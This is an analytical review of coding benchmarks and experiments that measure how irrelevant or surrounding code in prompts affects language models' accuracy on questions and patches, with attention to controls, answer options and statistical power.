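Elkoussy and Perez conclude that "noise tolerance scales with model size", but add that a model's architecture also matters. Llama lost less than the two smaller models, and the difference is probably real. With 10% of questions changed for each model, the gap of 1.27 points between Llama's loss and Gemma's is about 2.7 standard errors, and the gap between Llama's and Qwen's is about 2.5 standard errors.

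But the comparison doesn't establish that size is the cause, because it has only one large model and two small ones of about the same size. The models also come from three companies that trained them on different data. Llama's training data might have covered Django or matplotlib more thoroughly, in which case the model would depend less on the code in the prompt and irrelevant code would disrupt it less. If the retention rates are as close as the 10% assumption implies, the larger model was hardly better at keeping correct answers and mainly gained more new ones.

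*UTILMEM* (2026), which tested how models use records of long conversations, provides better evidence for the claim. It kept all the needed evidence in the prompt, added irrelevant conversations step by step, and shuffled the order. Larger models were more robust but still did worse as the irrelevant material increased. For code, a fair test would use several sizes of one model family. Elkoussy and Perez could have started with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which they ran in the oracle setting but not with distractors.

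### Possible reasons for the small losses

Losses of about a point have at least five possible explanations, and more than one may be true. SWE-QA includes none of the controls needed to tell them apart.

**Short prompts.** The gold code is never hard to find in prompts this short. A follow-up could vary the number of distractors, for example 2, 10, 50 and 200, and shuffle them with the gold chunks. Larger sets would include chunks from further down the search ranking, which resemble the question less, so the kind of distractor would change along with the length. A second set of prompts with random code of the same length would separate the two effects. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because in *UTILMEM* most of the damage came from the first few irrelevant conversations, and similar ones did much more harm than unrelated ones.

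Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the wrong options from the gold chunks, without seeing the distractors, so they represent misreadings of the gold code and would match an answer based on a distractor only by coincidence. In the invented invoice example, a model that relied on the old `parse_date` function would conclude that the program fills in today's date. If the four options were an empty date, an error, a skipped invoice and a swapped day and month, the model would find no matching option and would have to reconsider. When a developer asks an assistant the same question, there are no options to expose the mistake.

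One control is to ask the same questions without options. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models do worse without them on questions about long code. But someone then has to grade thousands of written answers. It would be easier to replace one wrong option with the answer that a distractor suggests, because scoring would stay automatic. If the loss grew much larger, the original options had been limiting it.

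A model may answer some questions without using the code, either by remembering a popular project or by picking the option that sounds most sensible. Gold chunks and distractors would then make little difference. All 12 projects in SWE-QA are widely used. *SWE-QA-Pro*, a later benchmark, avoids popular projects because models may have memorised them, and removes questions that models can answer directly.

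The control is a no-code baseline, in which the model sees only the question and the options. It would also show how large the losses are relative to the benefit of the gold chunks. If Gemma scored 25% without code, the gold chunks would add 47 points, and the 1.37 points lost to distractors would be 3% of that benefit. If it scored 60%, the gold chunks would add only 12 points, and the same loss would be 11% of the benefit. Comparing only the questions that a model gets wrong without code would be a stricter test.

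Some chunks labelled as distractors may contain useful code, which could be offsetting the harm from the others. One could test this by giving a model the distractors alone, or by replacing them with equally long chunks from a different project, which can't help. If the replacements caused a larger loss than the original distractors, useful code was probably offsetting some of the harm. A smaller loss would be harder to interpret, because code from another project is also easier to recognise as irrelevant.

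The models may be robust because they are good at telling which chunks matter. Ruling out the other explanations would support this one, but a more direct test is to edit the gold code so that the correct answer changes, leave the distractors alone, and check whether the model's answer changes too. In the matplotlib example, replacing `Size.Scaled(1.)` with `Size.Fixed(1.)` would make the plot exactly 1 inch wide instead of 4.8. A model that switched to the new answer with all the distractors present must have used the gold chunk, while one that kept the old answer was relying on memory or on something else in the prompt.

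The answer options and the lack of a no-code baseline seem to be the most serious weaknesses, because either could hide almost all distraction. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) also gives good reason to doubt that the small losses reflect general robustness, since it reports far larger losses when models are given hard negatives in text.

The most basic controls need little compute. Anyone could run a model on the public question sets four times: twice in the oracle setting, once with distractors and once without code. That would take 36,288 short prompts, each with a one-letter answer. Publishing the individual answers would let others calculate the retention rate, McNemar's test and the no-code comparison.

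### Results for newer models

The three models date from 2024 and 2025 and are far behind the best models of late 2026. Nobody appears to have published SWE-QA results for newer models, so we don't know how much irrelevant code lowers their scores on this test.

A more accurate model would at least make the result easier to interpret, because it would have fewer wrong answers that could become right when distractors are added. Suppose a model scored 95% in the oracle setting and 94.9% with distractors. Even if all its wrong answers became right, it would still have kept 94.6% of its correct answers. Llama's score also fell by 0.1 points, but this guarantees only that it kept at least 65.5% of its correct answers.

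## Gold files with and without surrounding code: SWE-bench and its successors

SWE-QA took its 12 projects from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which is also the source of the oracle setting for whole repositories. SWE-bench contains 2,294 issues (bug reports and feature requests) that the projects' developers had already resolved. A model receives an issue and some of the project's code, and must write a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add. The patch solves the issue if the tests for the new behaviour pass and no previously passing test fails.

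SWE-bench is out of date as a measure of what models can do. Claude 2, the best model in the original experiments, solved 1.96% of the issues from retrieved files. According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solves 97% of a vetted subset of 500 issues when it works as an agent that can look through the project. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models. The 2023 experiments are still useful because they varied how much code surrounded the lines that needed to change.

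### Three ways to fill the prompt

The projects average 438,000 lines of code, but the developers' own fixes changed an average of only 33 lines in 1.7 files. Jimenez and colleagues tried three contexts:

- The BM25 context is a pipeline setting. BM25 ranks whole files instead of chunks, and the best matches go into the prompt until it reaches a limit of 13,000, 27,000 or 50,000 tokens.
- The oracle context contains the complete files that the developers' fix edited, apart from test files.
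- The "oracle"-collapsed context contains the same files but shows only the edited lines and 15 lines on either side.

The gold code here is the code the developers changed, which may not be all the code a model needs. If the developers of the invented accounting program had fixed a date bug by editing only `billing/import.py`, the oracle context would omit the definition of `parse_date`. Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

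The table shows what happened as they raised the BM25 limit. SWE-Llama 13b is a model they trained for the task.

| | 13,000 tokens | 27,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average recall of gold files (%) | 29.6 | 44.4 | 51.1 |
| Issues with every gold file in the prompt (%) | 26.1 | 39.8 | 45.9 |
| Issues solved by Claude 2 (%) | 1.96 | 1.87 | 1.22 |
| Issues solved by SWE-Llama 13b (%) | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

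Claude 2 solved 45 issues at the lowest limit and 28 at the highest, even though far more prompts contained the gold files at the highest limit. The additional irrelevant files evidently hurt more than the additional gold files helped.

A rough calculation suggests how much the irrelevant files hurt Claude 2, which solved 4.8% of the issues in the oracle setting. If irrelevant files made no difference, it should have solved about the same share of the issues for which BM25 found every gold file. Even if it solved none of the others, it would have solved 1.3% of all issues at 13,000 tokens and 2.2% at 50,000. It actually solved 1.96% and 1.22%, so at the highest limit it lost almost half of the expected fixes. The true loss may be larger, because issues that share many words with the right file are probably easier than average.

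SWE-Llama did worse with BM25 partly because Jimenez and colleagues had trained it on oracle prompts, where every file needed an edit, while most files in the BM25 prompts didn't need one. The 13b version solved 3.97% of issues in the oracle setting and at most 0.70% with BM25.

### What collapsing the files changed

Hiding most of each gold file raised Claude 2's score from 4.8% to 5.9%, or from 110 issues to about 136. This gain can't be attributed to removing irrelevant code alone, because collapsing the files also shortened the prompts and revealed where the edit belonged. For a one-line fix, the model was shown only the surrounding 31 lines, which left little to search.

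Shortening the prompts also let more of them fit in the context window. Claude 2 produced patches for 2,138 issues in the oracle setting and 2,242 in the collapsed one. If it solved the 104 extra issues at its usual rate, they would account for about five of the 26 additional issues it solved. This affects the comparison more for GPT-4, which had a smaller window. *SWE-bench* reports in its text that GPT-4 improved from 1.3% to 3.4%, but its results table lists 1.74% for the oracle setting, or ten of the 574 issues in a random quarter of the benchmark. GPT-4 produced patches for only 462 of those 574 issues, compared with 2,292 of 2,294 in the collapsed setting. Among issues with a patch, its score rose from about 2.2% to 3.4%.

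Neither comparison separates the effects of length and irrelevance. Each additional BM25 file makes the prompt longer and usually less relevant, and collapsing the code reverses both changes. Some later tests separate the two effects by using prompts of equal length.

### LongCodeBench's random files

*LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) puts the gold files into every prompt so that scores don't depend on a search tool, then fills the remaining space with files drawn at random from the same project. This noisy-oracle test with random distractors has 600 issues, 100 at each of six lengths up to a million tokens.

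They chose random files over BM25 files because a search tool returns some files more readily than others, which makes its results a biased sample of the project. A random draw gives every file the same chance. Random draws vary more, but using more prompts can compensate for that, and one issue can supply many prompts because each draw brings in different files.

They also tried both methods with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a smaller version of the benchmark, and used logistic regression to test whether the chance of solving an issue changed with prompt length. The p-value was 0.005 with random files and 0.025 with BM25 files, and only the first was below their threshold of 0.01. This is weak support for random files, because the p-value measures how clearly success changes with length, not which sample of files is less biased. The two values also correspond to z-scores of about 2.8 and 2.2, a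 difference that could easily be chance.

The drawback of random files is that they seldom resemble the code the issue is about. In the accounting program, a random draw would probably bring in the code for drawing charts and leave out the old `parse_date` function. A model can dismiss the chart code by its subject alone, but to dismiss the old function it has to work out which of two similar definitions the program uses. Rando and colleagues removed the bias that makes search results confusing, so their test measures how well models cope with large amounts of code more than how well they tell similar pieces apart.

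*LongCodeBench* also has 443 multiple-choice questions, which GPT-4 wrote from discussions of GitHub issues. Each question's prompt contains the entire repository, with the files in alphabetical order. The table gives the percentages of issues solved and of questions answered correctly for three of the ten models. A dash means there is no result at that length.

| Prompt length (tokens) | Patches, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Patches, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Patches, GPT-4o | Questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Questions, GPT-4o |
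|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32K | 29 | 23 | 11 | 65.5 | 75.2 | 65.5 |
| 64K | 19 | 25 | 6 | 69.7 | 71.1 | 76.3 |
| 128K | 15 | 22 | 5 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 74.3 |
| 256K | 3 | 24 | – | 66.6 | 67.7 | – |
| 512K | – | 12 | – | – | 68.1 | – |
| 1M | – | 7 | – | – | 69.8 | – |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's patches got much worse as the prompts grew, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's held steady up to 256,000 tokens and then declined. GPT-4.1 solved only one or two issues at every length, even the shortest, so long prompts can't be its main problem.

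These figures can't be used to calculate a distraction loss, because no prompt contained the gold files alone. Even the shortest prompts averaged about eight files. The issues also differ between lengths. Apparently no repository appears at more than one length, since the repository counts for the six lengths add up to the total of 61. The million-token issues come from only seven repositories, so some of the decline may reflect harder projects.

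Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, again used BM25 to choose the filler but still included every gold file. With 64,000-token prompts for 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B solved 7% and GPT-5-nano solved none. GPT-5-nano had solved 31% of the same issues as an agent, in sessions that mostly stayed below 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. But an agent can also run code and correct its mistakes, and Raju and colleagues didn't test single attempts with short prompts. Many of the failed patches had wrong line numbers or named files that didn't exist, so we can't tell how many of the failures the irrelevant code caused.

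### Finding out which code a fix needs

SWE-QA labels a chunk as irrelevant if the question writer didn't use it. In *Compressing Code Context for LLM-based Issue Resolution*, Jia, Barr and Mechtaev (2026) used a stricter test, which was whether a model could still fix the bug after code was removed. For each bug, they searched the retrieved code for a subset from which Qwen3-Coder-30b could write a working fix, then deleted pieces until removing any one more would make the model fail.

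They succeeded for 3,157 bugs. The retrieved code averaged 49.6 pieces per bug, of which about four were necessary. In the largest contexts, with more than 200 pieces, under 2% were necessary. The model can evidently do without a deleted piece, but that piece isn't always useless, since either of two helper functions might make the same fix possible.

Jia and colleagues then trained a small model, SWEzze, to predict, without seeing the fix, which pieces to keep. The table shows how many of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified each of three larger models solved with and without SWEzze.

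| Context | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue and suspected fault location | 262 | 231 | 193 |
| The same, plus all retrieved code | 266 | 239 | 200 |
| The same, plus retrieved code shortened by SWEzze | 289 | 261 | 210 |

Adding about a sixth of the retrieved code helped considerably more than adding all of it, which hardly helped. SWEzze can only remove code, so the improvement over the full retrieved context must come from removing code or from chance. GPT-5.2's gain of 23 issues is significant under McNemar's test if no more than 137 issues changed in either direction, which seems likely. Qwen3-Coder-Next's gain of ten would be significant only if no more than 26 changed. As with SWE-bench, the prompts were shorter as well as containing less irrelevant code.

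Removing code can also create a distraction. One issue required a length limit on a username field, and the model solved it both with all the retrieved code and with none. Two other compression tools kept little except a function that checks whether a field is hidden. Without the rest of the code for context, the model copied that check into its patch, where it didn't belong, and the tests failed.

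### Fixing the location and varying the rest

Sam-Bodden (2026), in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, took the search for the right files out of the experiment entirely. He used all 71 issues in SWE-bench Verified whose fix edits at least two files, and excluded one because the developers' own fix failed its tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw the same gold files for each of the remaining 70 issues in three forms:

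- whole files
- the code to be edited, with the rest of each file reduced to skeletons (the names and signatures of its classes and functions)
- the code to be edited, with the rest of each file deleted

The model couldn't run code. It had one attempt at each issue, plus up to two retries if its edits didn't match the existing text. To avoid malformed patches, Sam-Bodden had the model quote the lines to replace and write the new ones, and a program built the patch from them. He also checked beforehand that every line the developers had changed was visible in all three forms.

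| Form of the gold files | Issues solved | Average context tokens | Context tokens per solved issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 19 of 70 | 25,426 | 93,700 |
| Skeletons | 23 of 70 | 8,629 | 26,300 |
| Rest deleted | 25 of 70 | 6,876 | 19,300 |

Deleting the rest of each file reduced the context tokens used per solved issue from about 94,000 to 19,000. Most of this reduction comes from the shorter prompts. It would have been almost fourfold even if the number of solved issues had stayed the same.

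Sam-Bodden preregistered the prediction that skeletons would beat deletion, but four issues were solved only with skeletons and six only with deletion. When so few results change, the exact version of McNemar's test is more reliable than the z formula. It gives p = 0.75, which is the probability that ten fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 4 to 6.

That p-value comes from comparing skeletons of the surrounding code with deletion, so it doesn't show that the full code is harmless. When whole files were compared with deletion, one issue was solved only with whole files and seven only with deletion (p = 0.07), which suggests that the surrounding code did harm. Sam-Bodden makes no claim from this difference, partly because deletion also shows the model where to edit, as collapsing did in SWE-bench.

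### What 70 issues can detect

Seventy issues are too few to detect anything but a large effect. With eight changed results, only a split of 8 to 0 would have been significant at the 5% level. For skeletons against deletion, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 6. Every loss that Elkoussy and Perez measured on SWE-QA is many times smaller than the width of this interval. By Singh's formula, showing that skeletons and deletion are equal within five points would take about 350 issues at this rate of change, but SWE-bench Verified has only 71 of this kind.

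Some of the 70 may also be impossible to solve. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* audited the 27.6% of the benchmark that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those problems (about 82 of the 500 issues) had tests that reject correct solutions. An issue whose tests reject every correct patch will fail with or without surrounding code, so it can't reveal a difference between the two conditions.

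Sam-Bodden repeated one condition with identical prompts, a control that SWE-QA lacks. With the surrounding code deleted, the first run solved 25 issues and the second solved 23, and six individual results changed. Of the 25 issues solved in the first run, 21 were solved again in the second, a retention rate of 84%, and 18 were solved in the whole-file run, a rate of 72%. Adding the surrounding code seems to have lost three more correct fixes than repeating the test did, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

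The result also applies only to a model that gets a single attempt. An agent that finds something missing can open another file, so deleting code should hurt its performance less. An agent that can run the tests may also notice when irrelevant code has misled it.

### Patches and multiple-choice answers

Irrelevant code can cause a patch to fail in more ways than it can cause a wrong multiple-choice answer. To write a patch, a model must find the right place, reproduce the existing lines exactly and make a change that passes every test, and an error in any of these steps means failure. Multiple-choice questions don't require the model to quote code. In Sam-Bodden's experiment, edits needed a retry for 24 issues with skeletons and 15 with deletion, because the skeletons led the model to quote text that wasn't in the real file.

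*LongCodeBench* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on patches fell from 29% at 32,000 tokens to 3% at 256,000, while its accuracy on questions stayed at about 66%. The two tasks come from different issues, and with only 65 questions at the longer length, a ten-point drop in accuracy could go unnoticed. Even so, accuracy on questions did not fall by anything close to nine-tenths, as the success rate on patches did.

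Formatting errors explain some of the earlier patch failures, but they have become much rarer. In the oracle setting of SWE-bench, only 67% of Claude 2's patches could be applied to the project. *SWE-GPU-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same setting for 417 tasks in software for graphics processors, and every patch from GPT-6-Astra could be applied. The model solved 49.2% of the tasks in one pass from the gold files and 58.3% as an agent that had to find the files itself. For such models, being able to build and test the code matters more than being given the right files.

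Developers' questions to an assistant fall between the two tasks. A written answer doesn't have to reproduce any line exactly, so irrelevant code probably does less harm to it than the large losses on older models' patches suggest. But a written answer comes with no answer options or failing test to expose a mistake.

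## Unrelated code in long prompts: LongContextCodeQA and SemTrace

SWE-QA adds a small amount of code that resembles the question. LongContextCodeQA and SemTrace instead surround the needed code with a large amount of unrelated code, which should be easy to ignore. Models mostly ignored it in one test, but most of them failed badly in the other. Much of the difference comes from the kind of answer each test requires.

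### An irrelevant snippet in up to 128,000 tokens

Four IBM researchers built LongContextCodeQA, described in *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (February 2026). They took Python questions from *LongCodeBench* and added questions about Java and COBOL, an old language that many banks and government agencies still use. The 114 Java questions cover four popular open-source projects, including Elasticsearch and Kafka. The COBOL questions cover a public program that calculates Medicare prices for hospital services and an internal IBM system that processes transactions.

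Two experiments used prompts of 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. The first placed the snippet needed to answer the question at the start, middle or end of unrelated code. The second kept that snippet in a fixed place and added an irrelevant snippet at the start, middle or end.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the second experiment at 128,000 tokens, for the three models that could read prompts of that length. The last column gives each model's percentage on the same Java questions in the main test, which used prompts of the same length without inserted snippets.

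| Model | Language | Answer options | Start | Middle | End | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | Java | Yes | 76.3 | 78.1 | 77.2 | 76.3 |
| | Java | No | 54.4 | 50.0 | 49.1 | 47.4 |
| | COBOL | Yes | 78.7 | 80.0 | 78.7 | – |
| | COBOL | No | 48.0 | 56.0 | 54.7 | – |
| Granite-4-8B | Java | Yes | 71.9 | 71.1 | 72.8 | 57.0 |
| | Java | No | 47.4 | 43.0 | 39.5 | 51.8 |
| | COBOL | Yes | 62.7 | 61.3 | 61.3 | – |
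| | COBOL | No | 34.7 | 32.0 | 32.0 | – |
| Qwen3-30B-thinking | Java | Yes | 70.2 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 64.0 |
| | Java | No | 64.0 | 66.7 | 61.4 | 53.5 |
| | COBOL | Yes | 74.7 | 78.7 | 74.7 | – |
| | COBOL | No | 65.3 | 68.0 | 57.3 | – |

With answer options, Llama-3.1-405B got 87 to 89 of the 114 Java questions right when the prompt contained the irrelevant snippet, compared with 87 in the main test. Granite-4-8B scored at least 14 points higher with the snippet than in the main test. An irrelevant snippet can't explain that gain, so the prompts must have differed in some other way. Possibly the researchers removed some of the needed code when they cut each main-test prompt to length, while the second experiment always included it. Whatever the difference was, the main test is a poor control, and the table doesn't show whether the snippet lowered accuracy, or by how much.

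Even a perfect control would have shown little here, because the prompts already contained tens of thousands of tokens of unrelated code and one more unrelated snippet hardly changed them.

The paper's abstract nevertheless describes "brittle behavior in the presence of irrelevant cues". The section on this experiment describes most models as relatively stable wherever the snippet appears, with a slight decline at 128,000 tokens when the snippet comes last. The figures fit the section's description better.

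The decline occurs only without answer options. Moving the snippet from the start to the end lowered the score in five of the six rows without options. In the six rows with options, the score never changed by more than two questions. This is weak evidence, because the same questions recur for each model and the changes are small. For example, Llama-3.1-405B answered six fewer Java questions correctly. If 10% of its answers changed between the two runs, the standard error would be about 3.4 questions, and a loss of six would not be statistically significant. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if the options concealed some of the harm.

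The COBOL results are even noisier. The reported percentages are consistent with totals of 26 questions at 32,000 tokens, 45 at 64,000 and 75 at 128,000. With only 26 questions, one answer changes a score by almost four points. Mistral-Medium's score at 32,000 tokens rose from 69% to 85% when the irrelevant snippet moved from the start to the end, a difference of four correct answers.

The position of the needed snippet mattered much more. In the first experiment, Granite-4-8B correctly answered 7 of 45 COBOL questions without answer options when the needed snippet came at the start of a 64,000-token prompt, and 28 when it came at the end. The same change in position raised Llama-3.1-405B's score on Java questions with answer options from 74% to 83% at 128,000 tokens. For these models, putting the needed snippet last makes a test with irrelevant code easier.

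### What the answer options contribute

Accuracy on the Python questions fell by 15 to 38 points when the IBM researchers removed the four answer choices and had another language model judge the written answers. They report a range of 15 to 35 points in their text, but their table shows a 38-point drop for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 80.5% to 42.5% at 32,000 tokens. On the Java questions, the drop ranged from 4 points for GPT-4o to 35 for Llama-3.1-405B.

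Guessing explains part of this. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 knew the answers to 42.5% of the questions and guessed the rest, it would score 42.5 + 57.5/4, or about 57%. The other 24 points must come from something else. A model can rule out options that contradict the code, or choose the one whose wording matches the code. Some questions may also be too vague to answer without the options, and the judge may have rejected some acceptable answers.

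The effect on a noise test is easy to work out. Let s be the share of questions a model can answer without options, and h the share of the remaining questions that the options help it get right. Then

accuracy with options = s + h(1 − s),

and if distractors reduce s by x, accuracy with options falls by only (1 − h)x. Pure guessing among four options gives h = 0.25, so a 10-point loss would appear as 7.5 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, h was 38/57.5, or about 0.66, and the same loss would appear as only 3.4 points.

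This assumes that the distractors leave h unchanged, which is uncertain. If it is roughly true, the losses of 0.1 to 1.4 points that Elkoussy and Perez measured with four-option questions could correspond to losses several times as large for written answers.

### Copying code and predicting what it does

Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, used tasks without answer options and found much more damage. They distinguish two abilities:

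- Lexical recall is the ability to reproduce code from the prompt word for word.
- Semantic recall is the ability to remember what that code does when it runs, which a model needs in order to predict its output.

Each prompt contained one target function among 20, 40, 60 or 80 other Python functions drawn at random from a public collection. The prompts ranged from about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and the target appeared at one of 11 evenly spaced positions. The lexical recall test put a random key at the start of every line and required the model to copy the function between two keys. The semantic recall test used 800 short functions from CRUXEval, an existing benchmark in which a model predicts a function's output or finds an input that produces a given output.

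They created a second test of semantic recall, SemTrace. Each SemTrace function takes a number x, adds a different random amount between −100 and 99 to x on each of 4 to 10 lines, and stores the results in a list. The lines are in random order. The paper's example has four lines, shown here with their results for x = 81.

| Line | Assignment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `arr[0] = x - 43` | 38 |
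| 2 | `arr[2] = x - 65` | 16 |
| 3 | `arr[1] = x + 88` | 169 |
| 4 | `arr[3] = x - 74` | 7 |

The function returns [38, 169, 16, 7] because the second line fills the third place in the list and the third line fills the second. A model can't predict these numbers from general programming knowledge without reading the lines. The chance of guessing all four is (1/200)⁴, less than one in a billion.

The next table gives medians for the six larger models. The drop is the difference between a model's accuracy at its best and worst positions, as a percentage of its accuracy at its best position.

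| Task | Accuracy without other functions (%) | Drop from best to worst position (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a function | – | 2.39 |
| CRUXEval, predicting the output | 55.38 | 53.36 |
| SemTrace | 86.19 | 92.73 |

The six models copied the target function correctly more than 95% of the time, wherever it was in the prompt. Their predictions of its output were usually worst when it was 60% to 80% of the way through. SemTrace was easier than CRUXEval when the target function stood alone, but accuracy on it fell more in a long prompt, so its difficulty can't explain the larger drop. Four models tested on JavaScript and PHP versions showed the same pattern. The median drops in JavaScript were 35% on CRUXEval and 80% on SemTrace, and in PHP they were 14% and 76%.

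These drops measure the effect of position, which differs from the distraction loss. With 80 other functions in the prompt, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B lost 53 points on SemTrace between its best and worst positions, a relative drop of 91.38%, so its accuracy must have been about 58% at the best position and 5% at the worst. It scored 85% without the other functions, so it lost about 27 points even at the best position. Percentage drops can also exaggerate the loss when a model's accuracy was already low. Codestral 22B and Gemma 3 27B fell to zero, but they had scored only 23% and 12% with the target function alone.

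Scoring makes SemTrace look more fragile too, because one wrong number makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose a model handles each line correctly 98% of the time, so that it gets the whole list right for a seven-line function 87% of the time (0.98⁷). If a long prompt lowers the rate per line to 70%, it gets the whole list right only 8% of the time. Accuracy on whole lists then drops by 91%, while accuracy on single lines drops by only 29%. Štorek and colleagues also counted the correct places in each list and found a more gradual decline, which is consistent with this calculation. The comparison between 53% and 93% therefore overstates how much more semantic recall suffered on SemTrace.

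The models also had to answer without writing intermediate steps, because the prompt asked for only the output and Štorek and colleagues wrote the beginning of the reply. Some models wrote `81-43` instead of 38, and the Gemma and Llama models did this much more often when the function was near the middle. They had found and copied the right line but hadn't done the subtraction. A model that can write out its reasoning before answering might do considerably better.

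### When familiar patterns stand in for reading

Štorek and colleagues argue that models often solve CRUXEval by recognising familiar code. If a function looks like a sorting routine, a model can predict a sorted list without following each line. They measure how much a task depends on the actual code by deleting lines from it. For a piece of code C,

sensitivity(C) = average over incomplete versions C′ of [R(C) − R(C′)] / [R(C) + ε],

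where R is the model's accuracy and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a model scores 80% on the complete code and 60%, 40% and 20% on three incomplete versions, the three terms are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the sensitivity is 0.5. A value near 1 means that the model fails without the missing lines, and a value near 0 means that it hardly needs them.

They produced 71,994 incomplete versions of the CRUXEval functions. When they ran these versions in Python, accuracy fell by 76 percentage points with one line missing and approached zero with more than 20% of the lines missing. With half the lines missing, the language models still had about 40% of their original accuracy at predicting outputs and about 56% at finding inputs.

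Not all of this resilience comes from memorised patterns. If the line that creates a variable is missing, Python stops with an error, but a careful programmer could often infer the line from the rest of the function. This matters for a noise test because a model that infers a line or remembers a similar function can answer without having read all the code. SemTrace's design largely prevents this, since nothing else in the function reveals the amount on a missing line.

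GPT-4.1 was the exception among the six models. It scored almost 100% on SemTrace at every position, although its accuracy on CRUXEval depended on position. Štorek and colleagues suspected that it had memorised sums of two-digit numbers, so they tested it on longer ones. With three digits it remained close to perfect. With four digits it lost up to 31 points when the function was near the middle, and with six digits it lost up to 43% of its best accuracy. Memorisation of the shorter sums would explain this, but longer sums also take more work, which may leave a model less capacity to find the right line.

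Either way, distractors can do damage that shows up on harder questions but not on easy ones. If a model can answer a share p of the questions from familiar patterns, and distractors lower its success on the others by x, its overall accuracy falls by only (1 − p)x. Answer options also shrink the measured loss, and the two effects multiply. With p = 0.5 and h = 0.5, a 20-point loss in the model's ability to use the code would lower measured accuracy by only 5 points.

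Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RepoReasoner*, provide some evidence against this simple account. They hid the expected value in a software test and asked models to predict it, either from the files that the test actually runs or from the files that BM25 ranked highest. They then changed the inputs and expected values so that models couldn't have memorised them. With the right files, this lowered the scores of all seven models by 3 to 9 points, which they attribute to memorisation. (Their rewriting tool was also supposed to make the tests more complex, so some of the decline may reflect difficulty.)

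Switching to BM25's files lowered all seven models' scores less on the rewritten tests than on the original ones. GPT-4.1-Mini, for example, lost 7.2 points on the rewritten tests and 12.5 on the originals. If memory had been hiding the harm from poor retrieval, the losses should have been larger on the rewritten tests. BM25 also missed some of the needed files, so neither loss can be attributed to distraction alone. Still, the result shows that preventing memorisation doesn't always make a measured loss larger.

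### How much models know without the code

The share p is hard to measure directly, but a no-code baseline gives an idea of it. In *Code-QA-Bench*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran one on 10 of SWE-QA's 12 projects. They wrote 528 questions answerable from the code alone and gave them to four models under three conditions: without the repository, with the code but no comments or documentation, and with the full repository. The models worked as agents that could search and open files. GPT-5.4 graded the written answers for accuracy, completeness and specificity, and the score was the average of these grades, on a scale from 0 to 1.

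| Model | No repository | Code only | Code and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.891 | 0.918 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.442 | 0.892 | 0.899 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.514 | 0.873 | 0.882 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.482 | 0.772 | 0.755 |
| Mean | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 |

The models got more than half of their code-only score without seeing any code. Vague but partly correct answers earn some credit, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the answers were right. But these models clearly know a lot about Django, matplotlib and the other projects. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the reference answers, which may have helped its score.

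Access to the code raised the average score by 0.357, so distractors that lowered it by 0.05 would cancel 14% of that gain. The 14% figure is a better guide to private projects than the 6% drop in the score, because a model can't have memorised code it has never seen.

Gemini-3.1-Pro scored slightly lower with documentation than without it, but the difference of 0.018 was just short of significance (p = 0.004, with a threshold of 0.003 to allow for multiple comparisons). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the agent spent some of its limited turns reading documentation that didn't help with these questions. If so, irrelevant material can harm an agent by using up its turns, an effect that can't be measured in a test with a fixed prompt.

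### Length as a separate cause

The random functions around a SemTrace target do two things at once. They introduce other code that a model could confuse with the target, and they make the prompt longer. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of length. They took short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the information and the question. They used three kinds of filler:

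- Essays by the investor Paul Graham, which are unrelated to the problems but still meaningful text.
- Blank space, which has almost no content.
- Masked text, which the model can't see. They excluded it from the model's attention, the calculation that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. The information and the question stayed as far apart as before.

They also checked whether models could still find the information. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited both the information and the question without error for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, yet its accuracy on these problems fell by 24.2%. Štorek and colleagues likewise found that a model may copy text perfectly and still fail to use it.

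Accuracy fell with the other fillers too. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's score on the HumanEval programming problems fell 50 points, from 57.3% to 7.3%. Du and colleagues conclude that length lowers accuracy even without distraction. But the same number of blank tokens lowered the score by only 19.4 points. If masking removes the distraction that blank tokens leave, it should lower the score less than they do.

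Liu (2026) gives a possible explanation in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. Masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers that does not occur in training, and this gap may itself cause errors. To test this, Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in neutral text and asked for the code. With 32,000 tokens of visible text, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly 96% to 99% of the time. When Liu masked the same text, accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%.

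Blank space can also lower scores. On general-knowledge questions, the same model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. Both controls that Du and colleagues used to rule out distraction may therefore have lowered scores themselves.

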